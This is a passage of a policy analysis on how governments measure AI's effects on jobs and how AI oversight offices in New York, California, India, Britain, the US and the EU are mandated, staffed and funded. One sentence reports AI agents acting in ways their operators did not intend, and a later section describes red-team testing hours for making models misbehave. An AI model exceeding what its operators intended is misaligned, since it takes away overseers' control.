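But among firms that kept their clients, those that adopted AI cut only 6%, or 30 posts. On these figures, the company would have cut 120 of the 200 posts because of the lost client alone and 30 because of AI alone. It cut the other 50 only because it lost the client and adopted AI in the same quarter, perhaps because losing the client forced it to make savings that AI had made possible. So AI eliminated 80 jobs in a company that was already in trouble and would have eliminated 30 in a healthy one. Both numbers are correct, but a form with a single box can record only one of them.

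The comparison also has weaknesses. Firms that adopt AI may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their staffing. For example, a company that expects a bad year might buy AI because it already plans to shrink, and the researcher would then attribute to AI cuts that the company would have made anyway. The bottom right of the table may also contain too few firms for a reliable average.

If the client left because it now answers its own calls with AI, AI accounts for all 200 job losses, but the company's own use of AI accounts for at most 80. The New York bill covers only the employer's own use, so the company's report would leave out the 120 jobs lost with the client. The client's report would leave them out too, because the client never employed those people.

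Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested a way to make such comparisons routine. In testimony reported by Roll Call, Palagashvili asked senators to link businesses' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, and to add workers' occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Employers would then only have to report whether and how they used AI, and statisticians would estimate the effect, which employers don't know themselves.

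California's AI-Unemployment Tracker uses unemployment insurance claims, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026), so it also avoids asking employers for their reasons. But a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim, so the tracker would miss people whom employers decided not to hire.

This could be a large omission. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. If 50 of the company's 500 staff had left in an ordinary year and it had replaced only 20, it would be 30 jobs smaller without dismissing anyone or filing a notice. Both the Warner–Hawley bill and the New York bill would count those unfilled posts. However, the federal bill counts a post only if someone held it in the previous quarter, so it could miss a cancelled plan to hire 40 graduates into new posts.

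### Three countries, three answers

Several research groups have made comparisons like these on a national scale in 2026, and they reached different results.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, published *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* in August. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks, whether or not employers use AI for them. The team's 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had put the relative fall at 13%. It used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers, and controlled for changes that affected each firm as a whole. This accounts for the loss of a client if it reduces employment equally across all of a firm's jobs, but not if it reduces employment only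 in the call centre.

In October the Banque de France published *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. It found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had fallen in Canada too, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

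The French and American results are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose that 10% of the people in exposed jobs are between 22 and 25, and that their number is 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Total employment in those jobs would be down by

0.10 × 0.19 = 1.9%,

provided that employers did not hire older people instead. A fall that small, spread over nearly four years, is easy to lose among ordinary changes in the economy. A serious problem for one age group can therefore coexist with a headcount that hardly moves.

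The Canadian result is a more direct challenge. If youth hiring fell by 15% in exposed jobs but stayed level in others, AI could account for the whole drop. If it fell by 15% in both, the likelier cause is something that affects all young workers, such as high interest rates. Palagashvili raised the same doubt about the American figures, telling senators that some of the slowdown in exposed fields may have begun before the main generative models came out. The countries may also differ. Canadian employers could have been slower to adopt AI, or quicker to cut all kinds of entry-level jobs when the economy weakened.

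The three studies measure different things: the number of young people in work, the flow of permanent hires and the cause of a general fall in hiring. An office told to report "the effect" of AI on employment would have to choose among such measures, and the choice would largely determine its conclusion. It could report that AI had opened a 19% gap for young workers, or that AI had left headcount unchanged, and cite a reputable study for either.

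A statute could limit that freedom by specifying what the office must measure. It could require separate estimates for hiring, employment and wages, broken down by age and occupation, compared with jobs that AI affects little, and given as ranges. The office could still say that it did not know, which would often be the right answer on the evidence of 2026, but it would find it harder to switch measures when the results became inconvenient.

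### A labour agency or the AI office

Most of the relevant data is about employers, which favours giving the duty to a labour agency. State labour departments already hold wage records for nearly everyone in ordinary employment, because employers file them for unemployment insurance. They also have statisticians and some experience keeping individual returns confidential. DIGIT will deal with a handful of developers and has no reason to contact the thousands of New York businesses that use their models.

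A labour agency, however, does not see what the models are doing. A developer could know within days that insurers were having its model write three times as many claims letters. That change might take a year to show in employment statistics, and the surveys behind those statistics are getting worse. Axios reports that response rates to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys have plummeted. An office that oversees developers could ask them for usage data by industry and region, and its staff would be better placed to notice when a company had defined "usage" to its own advantage. The British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee evidently thinks AI specialists can help, since it sought a meeting with AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce.

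Usage data alone would still reveal little about jobs. The insurers might be writing three times as many letters because they had dismissed their clerks, because the same clerks were handling more claims, or because a storm had damaged a lot of roofs. The data would also be incomplete. Developers often sell through cloud companies and may not know who the final customers are, and they cannot see how people use published weights on their own computers.

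Giving DIGIT the whole task would be a mistake while it has so few staff. Work on employment could crowd out its work on catastrophes, as chatbot cases could at ASSET. Developers might also be less open about safety problems if they thought the same officials were gathering evidence for a tax on automation. India's AI Governance and Economic Group nonetheless combines the two subjects, at least in name.

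The better arrangement is for a labour agency to measure the effects and for the AI office only to require usage totals from the developers it already oversees and pass them to that agency. This would reach developers that decline to join a voluntary scheme such as the federal hub, without turning DIGIT into a statistics bureau. New York would need to amend the RAISE Act to grant this power and to extend the act's exemption from the records law to usage figures, so that competitors could not obtain them.

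The two sets of data would also have to use the same industry categories. The Warner–Hawley bill would make employers report under the standard North American industry codes. If one developer filed its usage under "business services" and another under "professional users", nobody could match either to the wage records. Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked the same Senate panel for common definitions so that "we compare apples to apples". Developers would have to ask business customers for an industry code when they open an account, a small burden that few would take on unprompted.

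## How a duty to study becomes a rule

A labour department cannot prevent a layoff by counting it. Supporters of duties to study AI's effects usually hope for something later, which is that today's findings will shape the law a legislature passes in a few years' time. Their argument has three premises:

1. An office's mandate decides what it measures.
2. Those measurements supply the definitions and thresholds of later rules.
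3. Lawmakers use them.

All three have to hold in the same case. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the ones before it did, all three would hold only about a third of the time (0.7^3 ≈ 0.34). Even then, they would prove little about the study's effect if lawmakers would have passed the same rule without it.

The first premise looks the safest. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) argues that the European Union is planning without adequate information because no body is responsible for tracking AI's effects on jobs. It reports that participants at a Brussels workshop chose four things to watch: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in how firms organise themselves, and the share of national income that goes to workers.

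The choice among these indicators already favours certain rules. A fall in junior vacancies suggests subsidies for hiring graduates, while a fall in workers' share of income suggests heavier taxes on capital. An office told to track only junior vacancies would give legislators very little help in deciding whether to raise taxes on capital.

But a mandate is neither necessary nor sufficient for measurement. The Stanford economists found a gap in young people's employment using a payroll company's records, though no statute required the study. New York required employers to disclose layoffs caused by automation, but for a year none of them cited AI. So the first premise is true only in the weaker sense that a mandate makes some measurements much more likely.

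### Duties to recommend changes in the law

A duty to recommend amendments leaves fewer steps between a study and a rule, because officials have to turn their findings into a proposal. New York and California both impose this duty.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The duty does not cover other definitions, such as that of a critical safety incident. In New York, the bill published by the State Assembly requires DIGIT's yearly report to include "recommended updates to this article, if any" from 1 January 2028, so the office can propose changes to any part of the act, or none.

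Neither deadline had arrived by early December 2026, so it is not yet known how bold the advice will be or whether legislators will follow it. California's attorney general must also give the legislature a first report in January, an anonymised account of what employees of frontier developers have disclosed.

The data behind the advice will be incomplete, because an office's mandate can keep it from collecting evidence for changing that mandate. Suppose DIGIT receives twelve incident reports in 2027, nine of them about models trained with between 1 and 2 × 10^26 operations. That concentration near the bottom of the range the act covers would be a reason to ask whether the threshold is too high. The reports could not answer that question, because a company whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations has no duty to report anything.

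California's SB 53 addresses this only slightly. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models too, according to a 2025 analysis by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The provision leaves out companies that have built only smaller models, and frontier developers can decline to report these incidents.

The two laws also don't require the legislature to hold a hearing on the advice or the governor to explain why a recommendation was not adopted. California's lawmakers preferred this kind of advice to letting the attorney general adjust a definition directly. Setting a deadline for a public reply would take almost no effort. British ministers, for instance, normally answer a parliamentary committee's report within two months. A deadline would show which recommendations the government had rejected and which it had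 not read, without forcing anyone to agree with them.

### Where California's thresholds came from

California's SB 53 is the best American example of a study leading to an AI statute. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened an expert working group. He signed SB 53 three months after the group's final report, and the committee analysis describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

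The group's influence is clearest in the law's general approach. The group had favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 contains all three. It had also argued for outside assessment of developers, but lawmakers deleted the clause on independent audits to satisfy opponents.

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more computing than that. The figure was a little above the largest training runs of the time, and no measurement had shown that danger began there. SB 1047 used it the following year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 and then New York's act used the same threshold, even though California's own working group had warned against relying on computing alone.

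The revenue threshold for a large developer was the result of bargaining. SB 53 originally set it at $100 million, and its sponsors raised it to $500 million in the summer of 2025 to meet opponents' objections. A developer with $300 million in revenue is therefore exempt from the heavier duties, although no one had found that companies of that size were safer. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million in the same round of changes.

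This is poor evidence for the second premise, at least for numbers. Hurried drafters seem to borrow a figure from the last law and adjust it until enough people stop objecting. An office that wants to supply the next threshold should publish one early, in a form that legislative staff can copy into a bill.

### India's AI Governance and Economic Group

India went from a study to a mandate, then to plans for a law, in less than a year. It is the only one of the six jurisdictions to give a single body explicit tasks on both AI regulation and jobs.

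On 5 November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published its AI Governance Guidelines, which proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy. On 19 December, a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament that the guidelines relied on existing law and created no new audits or oversight bodies. The government's position was that "a new horizontal AI law", meaning one that covers every sector, "is not required at this stage" (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

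The economic part of the mandate came from the Economic Survey, which the chief economic adviser's staff prepare each year before the budget. Its chapter on AI, the Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, urged India to base its strategy on its own economic circumstances rather than copy richer countries. The survey called for an authority that could align the use of AI with "labour realities and social stability priorities", according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*.

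On 13 April 2026 MeitY created a body that combined the two ideas. Its name was the one the guidelines had proposed, with the word "Economic" added. So a study can shape a mandate, though this is a smaller achievement than shaping a law, since the ministry needed only a two-page order.

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) lists ten members. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, chairs the group, and his junior minister is vice-chair. The others are:

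- the government's principal scientific adviser
- the chief economic adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology
- a representative of the National Security Council's secretariat
- MeitY's own top civil servant, S. Krishnan, who convenes the group.

The group has no representative from the ministry of labour or the ministry responsible for skills, which is a strange omission because three of its nine tasks concern work. It must work with industry to draw up a ten-year roadmap that assesses which job profiles AI will affect, where the effects will be concentrated, and how far AI will replace workers or assist them. It must assess labour market effects in advance and develop transition plans that allow for informal work and for differences in skill and region. It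 must also sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", partly according to the "capacity for labour adjustment".

That third task is the one most likely to turn an economic finding into something like a rule. Imagine that a state-owned insurer wants AI to process claims that 50,000 clerks now handle, and that training schemes can move 20,000 of them a year into other work. Retraining everyone would take

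50,000 / 20,000 = 2.5 years.

The group could class the system as "pilot" and recommend introducing it over 30 months. If the government doubled the number of training places, the period would fall to 15 months. Ministers could apply the classification to a state-owned company without a new law, but a private insurer could ignore it because the order gives the group no power over companies.

A separate task for the group is to study AI's risks, regulatory gaps and the "need for legal amendments". This gave it a reason to discuss legislation from the start, whatever it found about jobs.

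On 29 April, sixteen days after the order, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that senior officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for everyone offering AI in India. The consultations meant to identify the affected jobs were planned but had not begun, so the group had no labour market findings of its own on which the officials could have based that expectation.

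Krishnan gave his reasons at a cybersecurity event in July. He said existing law had coped with the first problems, including deepfakes and labour-related issues, but new threats might require a new law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On this account, jobs were a reason to think the old laws were adequate. Later that month he pointed to the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, which was now restricting access to some frontier models. He took this as a sign of how far opinion had moved (IANS, 2026, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*).

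The group did discuss the law. AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, which relies on reporting by the newspaper Business Standard, lists the subjects that the group and its expert committee were considering, none of them about employment: the liability of AI developers, synthetic media, consent for the use of data, ownership of the data that models process, and a risk framework for new services.

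In October Vaishnaw announced a change of policy. On the 8th, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, he promised a consultation paper within a month. He called safety "the most important point" and also mentioned deepfakes (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). The paper would form the basis of the regulations and cover skilling and reskilling (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). Two weeks later he went further and said that AI's risks now justified a law. He did not explain what had changed his mind, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

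The paper is now late. On 6 December, about four weeks after the promised date, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation. So far, only the minister's previews indicate what the paper will say about work, and they amount to a general promise of training. He cited no finding by the group in the remarks that IANS, Aryan and EconoTimes reported.

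The group's influence is hard to judge because Vaishnaw both chairs it and runs the ministry that will write the law, and Krishnan is a senior figure in both. When either calls for legislation, an outsider cannot tell whether the group persuaded the ministry or the ministry used the group. Other studies were also circulating, including the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), presented two weeks before the order.

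Still, the timing rules out the simplest version of the causal argument. The group may well have helped by giving officials a place to work out what a law should cover, but that work seems to have come from its duty to look for gaps in the law and owed little to its duty to study jobs.

### Charging developers for lost jobs

A Californian ballot proposal would have tied AI companies' legal obligations directly to measured job losses. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) treats the displacement of workers as a cost that developers impose on others, like a factory's pollution. A frontier AI company would have had to "prevent, mitigate, or compensate for" the displacement its systems caused.

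A new state commission would enforce this, but only after finding, based on substantial evidence, that Californians had lost work or were reasonably certain to lose it. It would also have to find that the adoption of the company's systems or very similar ones caused the losses, and that the company's contribution was neither remote nor speculative. The company would pay no more than its share. The commission would reduce the amount owed if the losses turned out smaller than projected, and would refund or credit prepaid money if the displacement had not happened within three years.

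As an example, let the commission project that a type of model will cost 10,000 Californians their jobs, at $40,000 each in lost income and retraining, and that one developer is responsible for 30% of this. The developer prepays

10,000 × $40,000 × 0.30 = $120 million.

Three years later, only 4,000 people have lost their jobs. At the same cost and share, the developer now owes $48 million, so it gets $72 million back.

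The charge depends on the 30% and the 4,000, the kind of figures that economists have trouble producing. In the earlier example of a call-centre company that lost a client, AI eliminated 80 posts if one takes the lost client as given and 30 if one does not. At $40,000 a post, the harm would be $3.2 million by the first count and $1.2 million by the second. A statistician could publish both figures, but a commission billing the company would have to choose one, and the company's lawyers would surely argue for the smaller. Courts would judge for themselves whether the charge was proportionate.

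The proposal would also have let unemployment affect the release of models. Every company would need a plan for dealing with worker displacement and four other kinds of harm. The commission could delay a company's next major increase in capability for up to 180 days if the company's plan was materially inadequate, the weakness created a material risk of harm, and a competitor had shown that better practice was feasible. It could not delay the whole industry at once. The commission's definition of catastrophic harm would have to include severe economic disruption, with indicators such as unemployment. An imminent catastrophe could justify an emergency order.

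The proposal would have left a loophole for developers that publish their models' weights. It excludes models whose weights anyone may freely use and modify, although the decision to publish them would need an assessment. A developer that got through that assessment would not be responsible for the workers its customers later replaced.

The proposal needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot. It has not become law, and developers in California owe nothing for the jobs their models displace. Its drafting is still useful to anyone who thinks better statistics would lead naturally to compensation, because it puts the second and third premises in statutory form. The commission could not charge anyone without a measurement, and it would have to adjust the charge when the measurement changed. Those rules would require far more precise numbers than any labour agency could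 supply in 2026.

### The task force of 1986 and the law of 1988

American legislators have faced a similar situation before. In the early 1980s millions of workers lost their jobs when factories closed. William Brock, President Reagan's labour secretary, appointed a Task Force on Economic Adjustment and Worker Dislocation with members from business, unions, universities and government. It completed its report in December 1986.

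The members agreed that the federal government should pay for a much larger programme to help displaced workers, and that help should start as early as possible. They also agreed that workers do better when they know in advance that a plant is closing, but they could not agree on whether the law should require employers to give them that notice.

Congress legislated on both subjects in 1988. It put the programme for displaced workers into that year's trade act, and much of the design came from the task force. For instance, states had to set up units that could respond quickly when a plant closed.

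Compulsory notice was harder to pass. Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill in May, largely because it contained a notice requirement. In July, four months before a presidential election, Congress passed the requirement again as a separate bill. The bill was popular with voters, and on 4 August Reagan let it become law without signing it. The resulting law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff.

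The two laws are useful to compare because the same Congress passed both, and both followed the same study. Legislators largely adopted the task force's plan where its members agreed, and the president accepted it. The issue that divided the members became a political fight, which the approaching election helped to settle. The task force deserves little credit for the notice law, particularly because the House had come within five votes of passing a similar bill in November 1985, a year before the report.

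Research helped make the case for the notice law but did not set its terms. Congress's own research offices published studies in 1986 and 1987 showing how little warning most workers received, and supporters of the bill used them. The bill's sponsors first sought up to 180 days' notice from employers of 50 or more, then retreated to 60 days and 100 workers to win votes. Official statistics did not set the terms either. When the Labor Department began surveying displaced workers in 1984, it concentrated on people who had held their job for at least three years. The 1988 act has no such test. Its count of an employer's workers excludes only part-timers and people who have worked fewer than six of the preceding twelve months.

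An existing rule can also make study possible. New York can ask employers whether AI caused a layoff because a state law, written for factory closures and modelled on the federal one, already required them to file a notice.

### The case that events matter more

Sceptics of the causal argument think that accidents and elections produce laws, and that studies mostly give politicians a respectable way to delay. A minister under pressure to act appoints a commission, and the pressure has gone by the time the commission reports.

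In 1964, amid widespread fear that machines would cause mass unemployment, Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its February 1966 report proposed a guaranteed minimum income and a permanent programme of public jobs for people who could find no other work. Congress enacted neither. The alarm had faded by the time the commission reported, because unemployment had fallen from about 5% when it was created to below 4%.

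The commission concluded that weak demand in the economy was a bigger cause of the unemployment of the preceding years than automation. If the commission was right, a law restricting automation would have been a mistake, and the study was useful because it discouraged one. The number of rules that studies produce is therefore a poor measure of their value, because it counts every reassuring finding as a failure.

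The events of 2026 fit the sceptics' account better, since the American, British and Indian governments were not responding mainly to studies they had commissioned. The White House had spent a year trying to stop states from regulating frontier AI, but it built a testing framework within months of Mythos appearing. Britain's government began talking about legislation after AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend. India's IT secretary spoke of new threats, and his ministry blamed new models for the delay to its paper.

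Waiting for a study can also do harm when the problem is real. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) accepts that nobody knows how fast AI will displace workers but calls this "no excuse" for withholding policies that would help them today. Some policies, such as the Senate bill to extend unemployment benefits, don't depend on whether AI caused the job losses, so demanding more evidence of the cause is a delaying tactic. The same demand is reasonable for a charge on developers, which does depend on the cause.

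Groups still publish new studies. On 2 December a task force organised by the policy group Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker NVIDIA published 19 recommendations on AI and work, from labour data to how the economic gains are distributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that the group wants institutions to design or implement them within 12 to 24 months. The task force is bipartisan, as Brock's was in effect. But Brock had commissioned his report himself and could take it to Congress as the administration's own, while a private task force first has to find a politician who wants its advice.

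The political scientist John Kingdon took a position between the two camps. He argued in the 1980s that problems, proposals and political opportunities develop largely separately, and that laws pass when the three come together. On this view, the timing of a law depends on events such as an accident or an election, and much of its content comes from whichever proposal is ready. The two laws of 1988 fit this well, and so does SB 53, which took its approach from a report that an earlier veto had prompted. It would also explain why thresholds are so often borrowed, since drafters would use whatever number was available when the opportunity came.

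### Evidence that would separate the two

Counting laws will not show whether a duty to study makes a rule more likely. If 35% of jurisdictions with the duty passed a rule within five years, against 15% of those without, the effect would be large. Even then, a researcher would need roughly 70 jurisdictions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance. There are only 50 American states, very few have an AI office, and those that create one are probably keener on regulation to begin with.

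It is more promising to trace individual laws back to their origins.

| Evidence | If studies shape the law | If accidents and elections do |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Bills follow reports, even in quiet years | Bills follow accidents or precede elections, whatever offices have published |
| Numbers in the bill | Match an office's findings | Match an earlier law or a late compromise |
| Drafting records | Staff use the report from the first draft | Staff add the report after deciding what to do |
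| Similar places with no duty to study | Pass fewer rules, or different ones | Pass much the same rules at the same time |

The second row may be the most useful, because an unusual detail is hard to explain by coincidence. Many legislators would think on their own of requiring incident reports within a few days. But if they adopted a threshold that combined the computing used to train a model with the computing it uses to answer questions, at a figure that first appeared in an official report, the report would almost certainly be the source.

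California could provide a test in 2027. If the Department of Technology recommends a new definition of a frontier model in January and the legislature adopts it by September, in a year without a serious accident, that would be good evidence for all three premises. If the legislature ignores the advice and then hurriedly passes the same definition after an accident in 2028, the study will have shaped the law's content but not its timing, as Kingdon's account predicts. If it passes something unrelated, the result will support the sceptics.

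In India, a promise of reskilling in the consultation paper would show very little, since governments there were making such promises long before the group existed. A more specific clause, making the introduction of an AI system depend on how many workers a region could retrain, would be more significant. Krishnan based the case for a new law on new threats and treated labour as a problem that existing rules had handled, so such a clause would most likely come from the order of 13 April.

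## Independence, expertise and funding

An office with a good mandate can still fail if a minister can silence it, or if it cannot afford people who understand what a developer tells them. Every public office should answer to somebody, so independence is a matter of degree. Four tests help to measure it:

- who appoints the head and can dismiss them
- who sets the budget
- who can overrule a decision
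- where staff come from, and where they go next.

The table applies these tests to four offices. The British and European offices gave their staff numbers in 2025. The British budget is an estimate from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that put CAISI's budget of $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's.

| | DIGIT | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
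|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head answers to | Superintendent, whom the governor appoints | Commerce Department | Ministers, through the Cabinet Office since July 2026 (previously the science department) | European Commission |
| Budget set by | State legislature | Congress and the department | Ministers and Parliament | European Parliament and member states |
| Who can overrule it | Superintendent | Commerce secretary and, informally, the White House | Ministers | Commissioners |
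| Where staff come from | Deputy director came from an AI security company | Industry, research and government | AI laboratories, universities and government | Commission officials and contract specialists |
| Limits on the next job | Two-year bar on dealing with the department | One-year bar on senior officials lobbying the department | Possible conditions for up to two years | One-year lobbying bar for senior officials |
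| Staff | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Small team under an acting director | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 |
| Budget | $10.4 million for 2026–27 | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |

No statute gives any of the four heads a fixed term, and the turnover at CAISI shows how much that can matter. In April 2026 CAISI hired a director, and the administration fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the director of NIST has been acting head since. By October the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

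That month, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The officials would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had already invited to help manage the office. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

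Some observers think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, and they may be right. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the technology industry. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and Congress began asking why in August. If CAISI still published them, outsiders could compare them with other tests, and the critics' fear would be easier to dismiss.

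In June a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the office harder to abolish, but it would do little to protect the director unless it also limited the grounds for dismissal. The authorisation would only permit Congress to provide money later.

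DIGIT has had no comparable trouble, but it has hardly started work. In *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026), DFS's acting superintendent called it a "stand-alone office supported by DFS". However, the RAISE Act makes it report to the superintendent, so it is much less independent than that description suggests. The governor also influences hiring at lower levels. In August, *Assistant Director for Operations* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2026) advertised a DIGIT post two levels below the director. The governor's appointments office and the state's budget division must both approve the hire, who then serves "at the pleasure of the appointing authority".

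### What $10 million buys

New York's office, DIGIT, has slightly more money than the federal one. According to the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026), the legislature cut Governor Hochul's request for the office from $21.2 million to $10.4 million. Lawmakers also rejected her plan to regulate data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, so part of the cut may reflect a smaller workload.

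If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, $10.4 million would pay for about 41 people and $21.2 million for about 84. Forty-one people could easily read the filings of a handful of developers, but DIGIT's remit is wider than the RAISE Act. Asrow described DIGIT as the state's central body for "digital safety and technological governance".

Hiring the right people may be harder than paying for enough of them. The advertised post pays between $127,507 and $160,911 and calls for managerial experience and some knowledge of AI. Those requirements are reasonable for someone who manages filings. A researcher who could judge whether a developer had properly tested a model's ability to help with bioweapons might earn several times that salary at an AI laboratory.

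The new assistant director will also oversee contractors. Contractors can provide skills that the state can't hire at its salaries, but the firms that know most about frontier models often work for the developers too. Unlike the EU's regulation on model evaluations, the RAISE Act has no rule about contractors who also work for developers.

### Who pays for the supervision

General taxation funds CAISI and AISI, and the EU budget funds the EU AI Office. DFS reported in 2025 testimony, published by the New York State Assembly, that all its funding came from assessments on the companies it regulates and none from the state's General Fund. The RAISE Act extends such assessments to large frontier developers.

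As a purely hypothetical illustration, take an office that costs $6 million a year and charges six developers equally. Each pays

$6 million / 6 = $1 million.

If six developers split an office's $6 million cost equally, each pays $1 million. If one leaves, the office's costs hardly change, and the other five pay $1.2 million each. If three leave, the remaining three pay $2 million each. Charging by revenue can make the increase larger. A developer with half of the six companies' combined revenue would pay $3 million, and the other companies' bills would double if it left.

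In a recession, a legislature has less reason to cut an office funded by fees on developers, because doing so saves taxpayers nothing. Fees also seem fairer, since the companies that create the need for supervision pay for it.

Funding a regulator through industry fees doesn't fully protect its budget from legislators. New York's Department of Financial Services gets its money from the companies it regulates, but legislators were still able to halve the proposed budget for its DIGIT office because the department can't spend money they haven't approved. A law that let DIGIT set its own budget would make it more independent, but would leave very little restraint on what it could bill companies.

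An oversight office can come to depend on the companies that fund it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US federal regulator of savings banks, was funded by fees, and a bank could often switch to a different regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual, the largest bank it supervised, supplied between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008. A Senate inquiry found that the office had identified serious problems at the bank year after year and done little about them. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

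A large AI developer cannot choose another regulator in New York. It could avoid the fee only if it stopped developing, deploying and operating frontier models in the state. Saving $1 million is a weak reason to do that, so a threat to leave over the fee alone would not be very credible. The threat would be more credible if DIGIT gained the power to restrict models.

Pressure over the total cost is more likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, faced such pressure when American reactors began closing in the 2010s, leaving fewer to share its costs. The industry complained, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee per reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. Developers could ask New York's legislature for a similar cap, and legislators might find it hard to refuse because voters would not see any cost to themselves.

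Fines paid by the companies DFS regulates go to the General Fund, so the department does not gain money by punishing them. New York could let DIGIT hold a year's costs in reserve, so that one developer's departure would not immediately raise the others' bills.

### Why a financial regulator

DFS already had most of what a new office needs. It had 1,390 staff and supervised more than 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets (Insurance Journal, 2025). It registers companies, charges them fees, examines them and handles their confidential records. In 2024 it issued guidance on how financial companies should manage AI. Early in 2026 it began running its examinations of banks and virtual currency firms through a single online portal, a larger project than DIGIT's registration list.

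The department has also supervised a new technology before. New York formed DFS in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments, and in 2015, as Fortune (2023) recounts, the department began regulating cryptocurrency, which was still a young field. Its "BitLicense" required virtual currency businesses to get permission before serving New Yorkers. Several exchanges, including Kraken and Bitfinex, left the state rather than apply, and others waited years for a decision.

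New York's strictness looked wiser after the 2022 collapse of FTX, an exchange that had never obtained a licence there. Asrow called the state's system the strongest in the world, though that is the view of the official who ran it. The department was still supervising the industry in November 2026, eleven years after its first rules, when it told virtual currency companies to revise their advertising policies by May, according to *New York sets May deadline for crypto firms to update advertising policies* (2026). Among other things, the guidance calls for verifiable claims. An official who has checked a crypto company's marketing for such claims should be good at spotting a misleading sentence in an AI developer's transparency report.

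DFS's record with ordinary banks is less reassuring. It supervised Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, and DFS's own review found that staff shortages had slowed its examinations. DIGIT, with fewer staff, could have the same problem.

Several parts of this experience do not carry over to AI. DIGIT cannot refuse a registration the way DFS could refuse a BitLicense. Bank examiners learn what is normal by comparing hundreds of similar banks, but DIGIT may have only five or six developers to compare. The timetable also differs, since crypto companies have six months to rewrite their policies and AI models have recently doubled the length of cyber task they can manage in less time than that.

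Measurement is the largest gap. Bank supervisors require banks to hold capital, money that absorbs losses, and both the capital and most of the losses are measured in dollars. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) tries to build an equivalent for models that laboratories use internally. One of the measures counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave. Hours from independent testers with access to the model's internals count in full, while hours from independent testers who can only send it questions are multiplied by 0.2, so 500 of them count as 100.

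The idea is sensible, since counting raw hours rewards testing that finds little. But Mehta describes the weights as placeholders, and changing one from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the score without making the model any safer. Also, a bank's capital can pay its depositors after a failure, but nothing a developer sets aside can recover stolen model weights.

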